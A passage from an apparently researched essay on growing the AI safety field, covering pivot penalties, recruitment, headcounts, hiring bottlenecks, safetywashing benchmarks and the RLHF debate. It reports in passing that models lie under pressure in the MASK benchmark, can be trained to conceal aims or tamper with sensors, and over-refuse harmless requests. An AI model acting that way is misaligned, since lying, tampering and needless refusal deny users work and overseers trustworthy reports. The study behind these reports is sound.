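These figures mostly measure the initial loss of productivity from changing field. Scientists who stay in a new field gain experience there, and their later papers no longer count as long moves. The initial loss matters more when less time is available. For example, a newcomer who worked at 30 per cent of her usual productivity for two years and at full productivity afterwards would lose the equivalent of 1.4 years, which is 14 per cent of a ten-year career in safety but 47 per cent of a three-year one. Short timelines make safety research more urgent,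 but they also favour people who already know the field over brilliant newcomers.

The penalty is compatible with the success of outsiders after a star's death, although the two findings seem to conflict. If a thousand outsiders each write one paper with a 2 per cent chance of becoming highly cited, the field gains about twenty highly cited papers, even though most of the outsiders might have done better in their own fields. The outsiders who entered after a star's death also chose when and where to enter, whereas the pandemic pushed people into a subject many of them would never have picked.

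Changing field is difficult even early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes are at a disadvantage if they want to change discipline, before they have any reputation or professional network to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. The few who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish work of exceptional impact, even though they had to clear a higher bar. Admissions committees may therefore have had good reason for their caution, though another possible explanation is that departments support these students less well.

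Scientists also have to be willing to change topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how they respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers grants for research on topics it has chosen. The study covers grants from 2002 to 2009 and measures how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic on offer, according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH). Myers finds that it takes a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. The abstract of an early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a modest change at an extra $1 million a year per scientist, four times the usual funding. At that rate, moving a hundred established scientists would cost $100 million a year. However, the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which Myers thinks may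 more than repay the extra cost.

Scientists who are considering AI safety may need less persuading to change field than biologists offered an NIH grant on an unfamiliar topic, who gain little besides the grant. Some may already want to switch because they fear a catastrophe or expect AI to do their present jobs soon. But they would still need time to learn the field. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories; funders expect papers in return. A fellowship that paid established scientists to spend a year or two learning about alignment would cover the period when the pivot penalty is highest.

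### The wartime precedent

The American government redirected science on a far larger scale during the Second World War. Its new Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth about $7.4 billion in today's money, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). The office's medical research contributed to blood substitutes, malaria treatments and the mass production of penicillin.

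Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, examined every invention the office had funded. They found that the spending created clusters of high-technology industry across the country, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s, and permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies the office had paid for. So a government can change the direction of research quickly, and the change can last long after the emergency ends.

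But the study follows places and technologies rather than people. It doesn't show how well physicists or chemists performed after changing subject, so it isn't evidence against the pivot penalty. The wartime programme could also give many of its researchers tasks with results that anyone could check, such as whether a malaria drug cured soldiers. Safety researchers disagree about whether alignment has similarly checkable tasks.

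### Whether proven geniuses would do well in alignment

In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky is sceptical about recruiting famous geniuses to work on AI safety. The best researchers are easy to identify in fields with tight feedback loops, where people can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. Yudkowsky argues that these researchers may not do equally great work where feedback is slow or missing. They also chose a field in which others would recognise their talent, which may not have been the field that most needed it.

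He therefore expects little from paying such people millions of dollars to work on alignment. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie, and neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. He concedes that very talented people have better odds than someone picked at random, especially if they are in their twenties, care about the problem and have done the reading. He would be somewhat more hopeful about promising large rewards, to be paid once someone has produced good work.

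The evidence on scientists partly supports him. The pivot penalty suggests that success in one field does not reliably carry over to another. The olympiad results are some evidence against him, because teenagers who did well with very fast feedback went on to do well at research, where feedback can take years. But mathematicians can agree on whether a finished proof is correct, while nobody has a comparable way to check that a method will align a superintelligent system.

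John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is more hopeful about outsiders and more critical of people already in the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He thinks they work on easy problems rather than ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

He explains this mainly by selection. In his example, a newcomer, Alice, spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, including things its overseers can't observe. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge questions they couldn't settle alone. He gets small but visible results, so he carries on and his funders keep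 paying. Suppose a hundred people start on each kind of problem, and after a year 5 per cent of those on hard problems and 80 per cent of those on easy ones have results. If funders renew only the grants of people with results, 80 of the remaining 85 researchers work on easy problems, although nobody planned it.

Wentworth thinks other pressures have the same effect. A company that wants to build advanced AI quickly will prefer the safety theory most compatible with doing so. Individual researchers also avoid hard problems when they see no way to begin. A researcher might notice that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to judge it, see no starting point within a few seconds, and return to a version of the problem in which the sensors are reliable. She can always justify this afterwards, for instance by saying that future AI systems will solve the harder version.

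He proposes recruiting different people. He blames the field's dependence on effective altruism clubs at universities, which mostly bring in typical science and engineering students from typical universities. He thinks making progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, someone doing further research after a doctorate. He doesn't care about the degree itself (he has only a bachelor's), but he doubts that any short course can replace years of technical study. He says that physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see ways to approach them immediately, and he would like them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

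Wentworth doesn't try to prove in the post that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and he apologises for being unfair to the researchers he criticises. He also accepts that selection would favour easy problems even if those were the right ones. His evidence about physicists comes from his own experience, including a theory conference called ILLIAD, whose attendees had already shown by going that they weren't put off by the subject.

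Research on other fields gives mixed support to Wentworth's idea of a separate community. Outsiders in the life sciences brought in new literature once no dominant figure stood in their way, which suggests that some distance from the establishment can help. But the doctoral applicants had more success winning acceptance when they had a link to the discipline they wanted to enter. However, if Wentworth is right about the field's judgement, its acceptance has little value.

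One reply to both men is that most current safety research is experimental machine learning, which gives fast feedback. A team can train a model to conceal an aim, try a method for detecting that aim, and learn within weeks whether the method worked. A leading machine-learning researcher who joined such a team would be changing field only slightly and working under familiar conditions, so neither Yudkowsky's worry nor the pivot penalty would matter much. This fits Barak's expectation that alignment will advance through many rounds of experiment.

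Wentworth would call that searching under the streetlight. The researchers planted the hidden aim themselves, so their success doesn't show that they could find one in a far more capable system that was trying to hide it. Even if the two sides agree on how well the experiment went, they differ over whether results from today's systems will hold for stronger ones. If the results will hold, the field should recruit the best experimenters it can find. Otherwise, it needs people who can make progress with little feedback, and neither olympiad scores nor citation counts were designed to identify them.

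### How much carries over to AI safety

The finding of large differences in ability is the most likely to apply to AI safety, since nothing about the field suggests that its researchers should be more equal in ability than mathematicians. But the studies count publications and citations, which measure how much attention other researchers pay to a piece of work rather than how much danger it removes. If Wentworth is right, the most cited safety papers could be the ones that explain the most about unimportant questions.

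The results on star scientists are harder to apply to AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues studied life scientists who mostly work in small, nearly independent subfields, and they warn against extending their results to fields with a different structure. They give particle physics as an example of a field that might behave differently. Much AI safety research is closer to particle physics in this respect, because it happens inside a few companies, on computers that large teams share.

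The pivot penalty could be smaller in AI safety than elsewhere, because newcomers to a young field have less to learn. AI systems that can write code and explain unfamiliar papers may have reduced it further, and most of the careers in these studies predate those systems. But some of what safety researchers know has never been shared outside the companies where they work, which makes it harder for outsiders to catch up.

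People who choose AI safety at the start of their careers have no earlier specialism to give up, which is a reason to recruit able students before they settle on another field. But they take a long time to train. Among olympiad contestants who earned a mathematics doctorate, nine in ten had done so within 13 years of their last contest. Someone who competed in 2026 might not finish until the late 2030s, which would be too late for the shorter deadlines unless she could do useful work long before then.

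In the earlier table of recruits, an exceptional recruit was estimated to lower the risk of catastrophe by 88 in a million, and an average one who is hard to replace by 6 in a million. If the full pivot penalty applied, so that moving from a distant field permanently reduced a researcher's usefulness as sharply as it reduces the chance of a highly cited paper, those figures would fall to about 26 and less than 2. The exceptional newcomer would still be worth more than four average researchers already in the field, but an average newcomer would be worth less than a third of one and might do more good by staying in her original field.

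## Counts of papers, people and vacancies

The value of one more recruit depends on how many people already do the work. In the logarithmic model, an average newcomer lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 16 in a million if the field has 1,100 people, but by only 6 in a million if it has 3,000. The field's total size is also a poor guide to what a particular recruit would add if the field is short of one kind of person while turning away another.

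### Safety's share of conference papers

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts, into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety.

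| Year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a percentage of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3 |

There were about 300 other papers for every safety paper in 2019, and 11 in 2026. By this measure, safety research has become far less neglected.

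A model given only titles and abstracts will misclassify some papers, especially because the line between safety and reliability is blurred. A constant error rate can't explain the rise, because the model classified only nine of 2,701 papers as safety research in 2019, so it can't have wrongly included more than 0.3 per cent that year. But the error rate may have risen, because many more papers now fall near the line, such as those on false or harmful answers from chatbots. Researchers may also have begun to describe the same work as safety research because the label has become more respectable.

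Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers. The next largest are alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), which means making systems hard to fool with specially crafted inputs, and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These four account for nearly three quarters of the safety papers. Only 34 papers deal with scheming and deception, and nine with control, which aims to stop a system doing harm even if it is misaligned. Just five use model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. If alignment is at level 7 of the ladder of difficulty, experiments with model organisms matter most. Counting conference papers misses some of this work, though, because companies and non-profits often publish it as reports and blog posts.

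The group also searched the papers' full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could obtain. Even allowing for the roughly one in ten affiliations that the search missed, more than four in five safety papers now come from people with no visible connection to the organisations that have tried to build the field.

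This weakens the case for recruiting people just to write more safety papers, since other researchers are taking up the subject on their own. It's less clear how much their papers reduce the danger. The group didn't score papers for their relevance to catastrophic risk, because it found that language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed. It concluded that the field should now work on the quality and relevance of its research, not only on the number of papers and researchers.

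### How many people work on safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The author listed every organisation they could find and guessed each one's size from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Organisations on the list that started in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the 600 technical posts, including 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute.

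Several readers thought the numbers were too low. The list gave Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff, but one reader believed its team had more than 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley counted about 18 technical people there, while the list had ten, and added that many Chinese groups were missing. The count also leaves out academics who study safety but don't call themselves safety researchers, and company staff who work on it part of the time. A few entries are too high. The list includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks of very advanced AI.

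One reader noticed that the author's revisions of earlier years had all been upward, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the latest count. The author replied that part of the revision came from a new method, which gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it began and so inflates the early figures. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gives a range of 1,100 to a few thousand people, and notes that a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000. No newer count of similar detail seems to exist. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring lists a reliable headcount among the things its author wished someone would publish.

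The trend in safety staff is clearer than the total. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports growth from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. In the 2025 count, technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year, which is probably too low because the early figures were inflated. Another reader estimated that capability research grows by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If capability staff grew by 35 per cent a year and safety staff by 21, the ratio of safety to capability researchers would halve in a little over six years. This is compatible with safety's rising share of conference papers, because most of those papers come from people the headcount misses.

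People disagree about whether a thousand people are enough. One reader of the count called the numbers puny beside those working on climate change. The author's reply cited rough estimates from ChatGPT that the Human Genome Project involved about 3,000 researchers, the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine about 2,000, and the Apollo programme 400,000 people. It concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The reader accepted that this might be enough but thought having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. Their disagreement is partly about where alignment lies on Olah's chart, since a problem like the genome needs far fewer people than one like Apollo.

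### The call for a third of research budgets

In a 2024 article in *Science*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The conference count for 2023 was within that range, at 1.5 per cent. The share has since risen by about two percentage points a year and would reach a third in about 2038 at that rate.

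Money is harder to track, because companies don't usually publish how they divide their research budgets. No leading company is known to have met the target. Charitable funders disclose more. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million to AI safety, over twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million to AI work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and probably the largest charitable funder in the field, gave about $1 billion to all causes, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could not establish how much went to AI safety.

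Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI that year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Even if Coefficient Giving had spent the whole billion on safety, the three funders' total would have been less than 0.4 per cent of that amount. The comparison is rough, since much of the private investment pays for things other than research.

It also leaves out governments and companies. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that venture capitalists have invested about $268 million in safety start-ups. Interpretability received about $1 million in grants but attracted 37 times the scientific attention expected from that sum, presumably because companies and universities paid most of the researchers. Grants are therefore a poor guide to how much safety research takes place. What AI companies spend on their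 own safety teams matters most for the one-third target, but outsiders can't see that figure.

### Thousands of trainees and few supervisors

Most newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which are training programmes that often last about three months and pair each participant with a mentor. Two 2026 reviews of the field's hiring forecast that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, three to four times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 headcount. If the organisations in that count grew by 21 per cent, they would create about 130 technical posts, or one for every 16 to 20 graduates.

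The real odds are better than this because the headcount leaves out many employers, departing staff free up posts, and some people attend two or three fellowships in a row. One well-known programme reports that 80 per cent of those who attended before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. But the programme is unusually selective, and its earlier graduates faced less competition.

Fellowships are also hard to get into. Many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, says programmes like its own accept 1 to 5 per cent. Even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. If applicants' scores and true ability both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, a programme that admits the top-scoring 3 per cent will admit only about one in five of the most able 3 per cent. The others may succeed elsewhere or give up.

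Rejection letters could direct applicants to work that suits them better. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collected letters from more than twenty organisations and found that almost all of them advised people to reapply. That is good advice for someone who narrowly missed a place, but not for someone who applied for research and would do better in policy or operations. A few programmes adapt their letters to the reason for rejection, and one has seven versions.

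Employers want people who can already work independently. In late 2025 MATS, a large fellowship programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so even organisations with money to spare can't take on beginners. When they hire, they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also describes demand for people who can lead work independently from the start.

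AI systems seem to be making the problem worse for juniors. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, but beginners often accept it, so someone has to rewrite it later. They expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for technical tasks and more people with research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and abandon bad ones.

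*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which MATS published in 2024 from an earlier round of 31 interviews, divided researchers into "Iterators", who test and refine existing ideas, "Connectors", who create new lines of research, and "Amplifiers", who manage and communicate. Large AI companies then wanted experienced Iterators most. Employers still prefer Iterators, but most of the technical organisations in the later interviews expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, the field will increasingly need the rare people Wentworth wants to recruit, although he would doubt that the usual fellowships can find them.

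MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it chose the organisations itself. MATS and BlueDot both run training programmes, so they have an interest in how employers describe the shortage. However, the conclusion that beginners are plentiful and supervisors scarce doesn't serve the interests of organisations that mainly train beginners.

### Vacancies that hundreds of applicants don't fill

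Managers and operations staff are in short supply even though employers receive many applications, and posts stay empty for months. One organisation had 670 applicants for one special projects post. Two organisations launching a training programme for such staff reported that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified candidates, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer qualified candidates. By their count, about seven fellowships would train some 300 people for non-research work in 2026.

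Two career changers interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead or recruit for its organisations. In these accounts, employers had good reasons to be cautious about hiring. Some applicants had used AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the post that they couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obviously suitable background excelled.

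The applicants thought employers often failed to recognise ability. One went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Others were asked which events they had attended, or met interviewers who knew little about the job. One hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified enough to advance, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of suitable people.

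If competent managers don't apply, the field has to attract or train more of them, but if employers overlook them, it has to change how it hires. The dispute is partly about how long an outsider needs to learn about AI safety. One organisation hired a senior professional with no background in the subject, who learned enough within weeks and proved very effective. Others argue that people who run fellowships or advise donors need years of contact with the field to tell good projects from bad. Both could be right, since an accountant needs less of this knowledge than someone who decides which researchers to fund.

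This evidence is weak. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about how hard it is to enter the field, so people who had found jobs easily were less likely to take part. For that article, the interviewers approached about 20 organisations and drew on seven interviews and one written reply. One small research organisation told them it had no such shortage, because it had just filled its operations post through a recommendation. Recommendations can help employers fill posts while making the field harder for outsiders to enter.

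Grantmaking has a similar bottleneck. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide how to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, or at least $3 million each, and they leave promising proposals unfunded because they lack time to assess them. According to its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead*, MATS plans to double in size by filling more than 40 full-time posts within a year.

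### A beginner, a senior scientist and a manager

These shortages make a typical beginner in technical research easy to replace, like the recruits in the earlier table, because another strong candidate would usually take the same fellowship place. A beginner adds more by going where supervision is available or fewer people apply. Universities are one possibility, since most safety papers now come from outside the dedicated organisations. Computer security is another. Few programmes teach it, but by one analysis, nearly half of the posts at leading AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required it. Someone whose early work shows exceptional ability is harder to replace, because the field selects so imprecisely that it has probably overlooked others like her.

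A senior scientist can relieve the shortage of supervisors as well as do research. Suppose she produces ten units of research a year working alone. If she spends 40 per cent of her time supervising four juniors, and each produces two units that they couldn't have produced without her, the total rises to fourteen. If the juniors would have found equally good supervisors elsewhere, she adds only six units, and she should have kept to her own research. Her supervision is therefore valuable because supervisors are scarce. But a scientist from another field can't supervise well immediately, because she first has to learn which questions in AI safety are worth asking. The pivot penalty therefore affects her students' work as well as her own.

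A skilled manager may add more than most researchers. An organisation might have money for five more researchers but nobody to recruit and manage them. Hiring a manager would then add five researchers' work, less whatever they would have done elsewhere. If they would have done nothing useful otherwise, a scientist who could fill either post should manage unless she is more than five times as productive as the average recruit. An exceptional researcher might be, so she should probably stay in research, while many very good researchers would do more as managers. Research managers don't have to be outstanding scientists, but the field's incentives favour research. Its training programmes mostly select researchers, and leading an organisation brings more responsibility with little extra pay or status.

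## Tests of whether safety research also advances capabilities

Recruiting able people to safety research could do harm if their discoveries also speed the development of dangerous systems. A method that makes an AI system do what its users want also makes it more useful, so its developer earns more and can spend more on its successor. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, for instance to create new weapons, whether or not a system escapes control. If he is right, better control leaves most of the danger in place and makes it arrive sooner.

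Safety work could also remove a reason not to release a system. In an example from *When is AI safety research harmful*, a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies is unprofitable, so no company would sell it. Researchers who fixed the failures that customers notice, but missed a rarer and worse one, could help put a dangerous system on the market. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that without regulation, new safety standards will slow down the cautious companies that adopt them and let reckless companies that ignore them take the lead.

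All these effects are possible, but their size matters. A small acceleration could be a fair price for a large gain in safety.

### Reporting two gains instead of one

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that researchers report how much a new safety method improves both a safety measure, such as the ability to spot unusual inputs, and general capability, such as accuracy in recognising images. They call a general improvement that comes as a side effect a "capabilities externality". A method passes their test if it improves safety by more than ordinary progress in AI would. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general capability almost unchanged.

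An invented example shows why one figure isn't enough. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and an overconfident one is dangerous because people trust its mistakes. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For a system that always states the same confidence,

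Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

| System | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Larger model | 90% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Original model, overconfidence removed | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |

Both models are overconfident by ten percentage points, but the larger one has a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. Removing all of the overconfidence improves the score by only 0.01. A company that published only the Brier score could present the larger model as a safety advance. If it had to report accuracy and calibration separately, readers would see that accuracy had risen by 30 points and calibration hadn't improved.

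Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study the dangers of stronger systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will build stronger systems anyway. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* gives them some support. It classes only 1.9 per cent of safety papers from 2025 as dependent on frontier AI, compared with 6.5 per cent in 2023. But the share is 7.3 per cent among the most cited quarter of papers, and more capable models often made safety techniques work better.

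### Safetywashing

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika were part of a group that applied the same idea to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical questions, and put the scores on a common scale.
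2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models and became each model's capability score.
3. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

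| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in scalable oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions (used in scalable oversight research) | 0.78 |
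| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists automated attacks on its safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

General ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the first five benchmarks in the table follow capability at least as closely as capability tests follow each other. About half of all the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The calibration result matched the invented example. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while for a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy it was only 0.20.

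Ren and colleagues conclude that new safety benchmarks should report this correlation, and that researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. That is sensible advice, but a correlation across models doesn't show how a particular method affects capabilities. Someone could make one model more truthful without making it more capable, even though more capable models are usually more truthful. Companies may also put more safety training into their strongest models, which would raise the correlation. And a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important.

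### What later studies confirmed and revised

Several of the same researchers then built a test that separates honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model a factual question neutrally, then give it a task that pressures it to say something false. A model has lied if it first states the American poverty rate correctly and then invents a different figure for a press release, but it is honest but mistaken if it gives the same wrong figure both times. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Companies had been reassured by results from tests like TruthfulQA, which measured accuracy rather than honesty.

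Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and confirmed that several kinds of safety benchmark follow capability more closely than they follow each other. Ren and colleagues had found most bias tests fairly independent of capability, though they warned about one part of a test called BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that overall accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in commercial model releases, follows reasoning ability more closely than it follows other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

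They also found that models which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. A company can therefore improve its model's refusal score by making it refuse more requests of every kind, and a report that covers only safety and general capability might not show this. The balance test for this kind of work needs a third figure, the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

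Whether a safety benchmark appears to track general capability can depend on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Models' official scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of safe records they recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score.

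Small samples also make these correlations uncertain. The figure of 0.16 comes from 20 models, and the correlation among the first nine was 0.85. *Safetywashing* used more models, but even with 26 independent ones, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Its strongest correlations are probably real, but the ranking of the weaker ones is unreliable.

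*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a set limit. On present evidence, a project's eligibility could depend on which metric and models its researchers chose for the test.

### Learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is RLHF, the training on people's ratings that lay behind the first successful chatbots. Developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

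chance that people prefer answer A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that 73 per cent of people would choose A. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This allows a limited number of human judgements to guide a very large amount of training.

Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano began writing about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. His manager there, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people immediately rather than simulate it. Christiano expected RLHF to fail on systems whose work people can't judge. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods on top of it, such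 as debate between AI systems. His colleagues finished a version for language models in 2019, and others at OpenAI later applied it to products, including ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

Christiano defended this work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important, and that safety researchers account for only a small part of AI progress. He also argued that making systems less useful to delay them would be risky, because people would underestimate what AI could do and progress would be more abrupt when they found out. His own "wild" guess was that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

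A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's success to its free, convenient chat window and to better underlying models. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved aggressively towards users, as evidence that a chatbot trained without RLHF wasn't good enough to sell. But this argument relied on someone's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Comparisons between OpenAI's models were also unclear, because the versions may have differed in more than their use of RLHF.

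Their estimates were closer than they had seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted this as plausible, and guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. The critic thought the extra money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had intensified the race between companies far more than that.

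Suppose other safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point a year. Losing two weeks of that work would leave the risk about 0.04 points higher, so RLHF did good overall if it lowered the risk by more than that. If the loss was twenty weeks, RLHF must have lowered the risk by more than about 0.4 points to have done good overall. If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, both the benefit and the harm are smaller.

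### Why a useful method may be worth the risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika give learning from people's preferences as an example of safety research that also advances capabilities. They argue that people prefer cleverer answers, so training on their preferences rewards general ability. Christiano answers that a field avoiding everything that makes AI useful might do no engineering at all, and would be badly prepared to put its ideas into practice. A safety method that improves the product also imposes little or no safety tax, so developers are more likely to adopt it.

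In a hypothetical case, two methods would each lower the risk by 2 percentage points if developers used them. The first also makes systems more useful, so developers have a 90 per cent chance of adopting it, but its adoption would speed up AI enough to add 0.1 points of risk. Its expected benefit is 0.9 × (2 − 0.1), or about 1.7 points. The second has no effect on capability and only a 20 per cent chance of adoption, so its expected benefit is 0.4 points.

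That result holds only if the method reduces the danger. If alignment is so hard that the first method does nothing to make very powerful systems safer, its only effect is to speed up AI development. Christiano accepts that this would be a strong argument against RLHF, though he doesn't think the approach is hopeless. He also rejects the idea that all progress on RLHF counts as progress on alignment, and wants researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses.

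The balance test would address only part of this dispute. It can show whether a method raises a model's scores, but no benchmark measures the critic's main concern, which was that a popular product would attract money and rivals.

### Work that carries the least risk

Research on removing dangerous knowledge from a model is among the least likely to advance capabilities, because success makes the model less capable in the relevant area. Making safeguards harder to bypass also seems unlikely to improve general ability, since resistance to attacks correlates weakly or negatively with it. Both could still help a company release a powerful model that it would otherwise have held back.

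Hendrycks and Mazeika show that researchers can improve anomaly detection, which warns operators when a system meets unfamiliar inputs or behaves strangely, without substantially raising a model's general accuracy. Work on calibration and honesty is also promising if researchers measure these separately from a model's knowledge. In the MASK experiments, simple methods, including one that directly changes a model's internal activity, made models somewhat more honest.

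Theoretical research relies least on advanced AI systems, according to *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*. It could still advance capabilities, and developers may find it harder to use.

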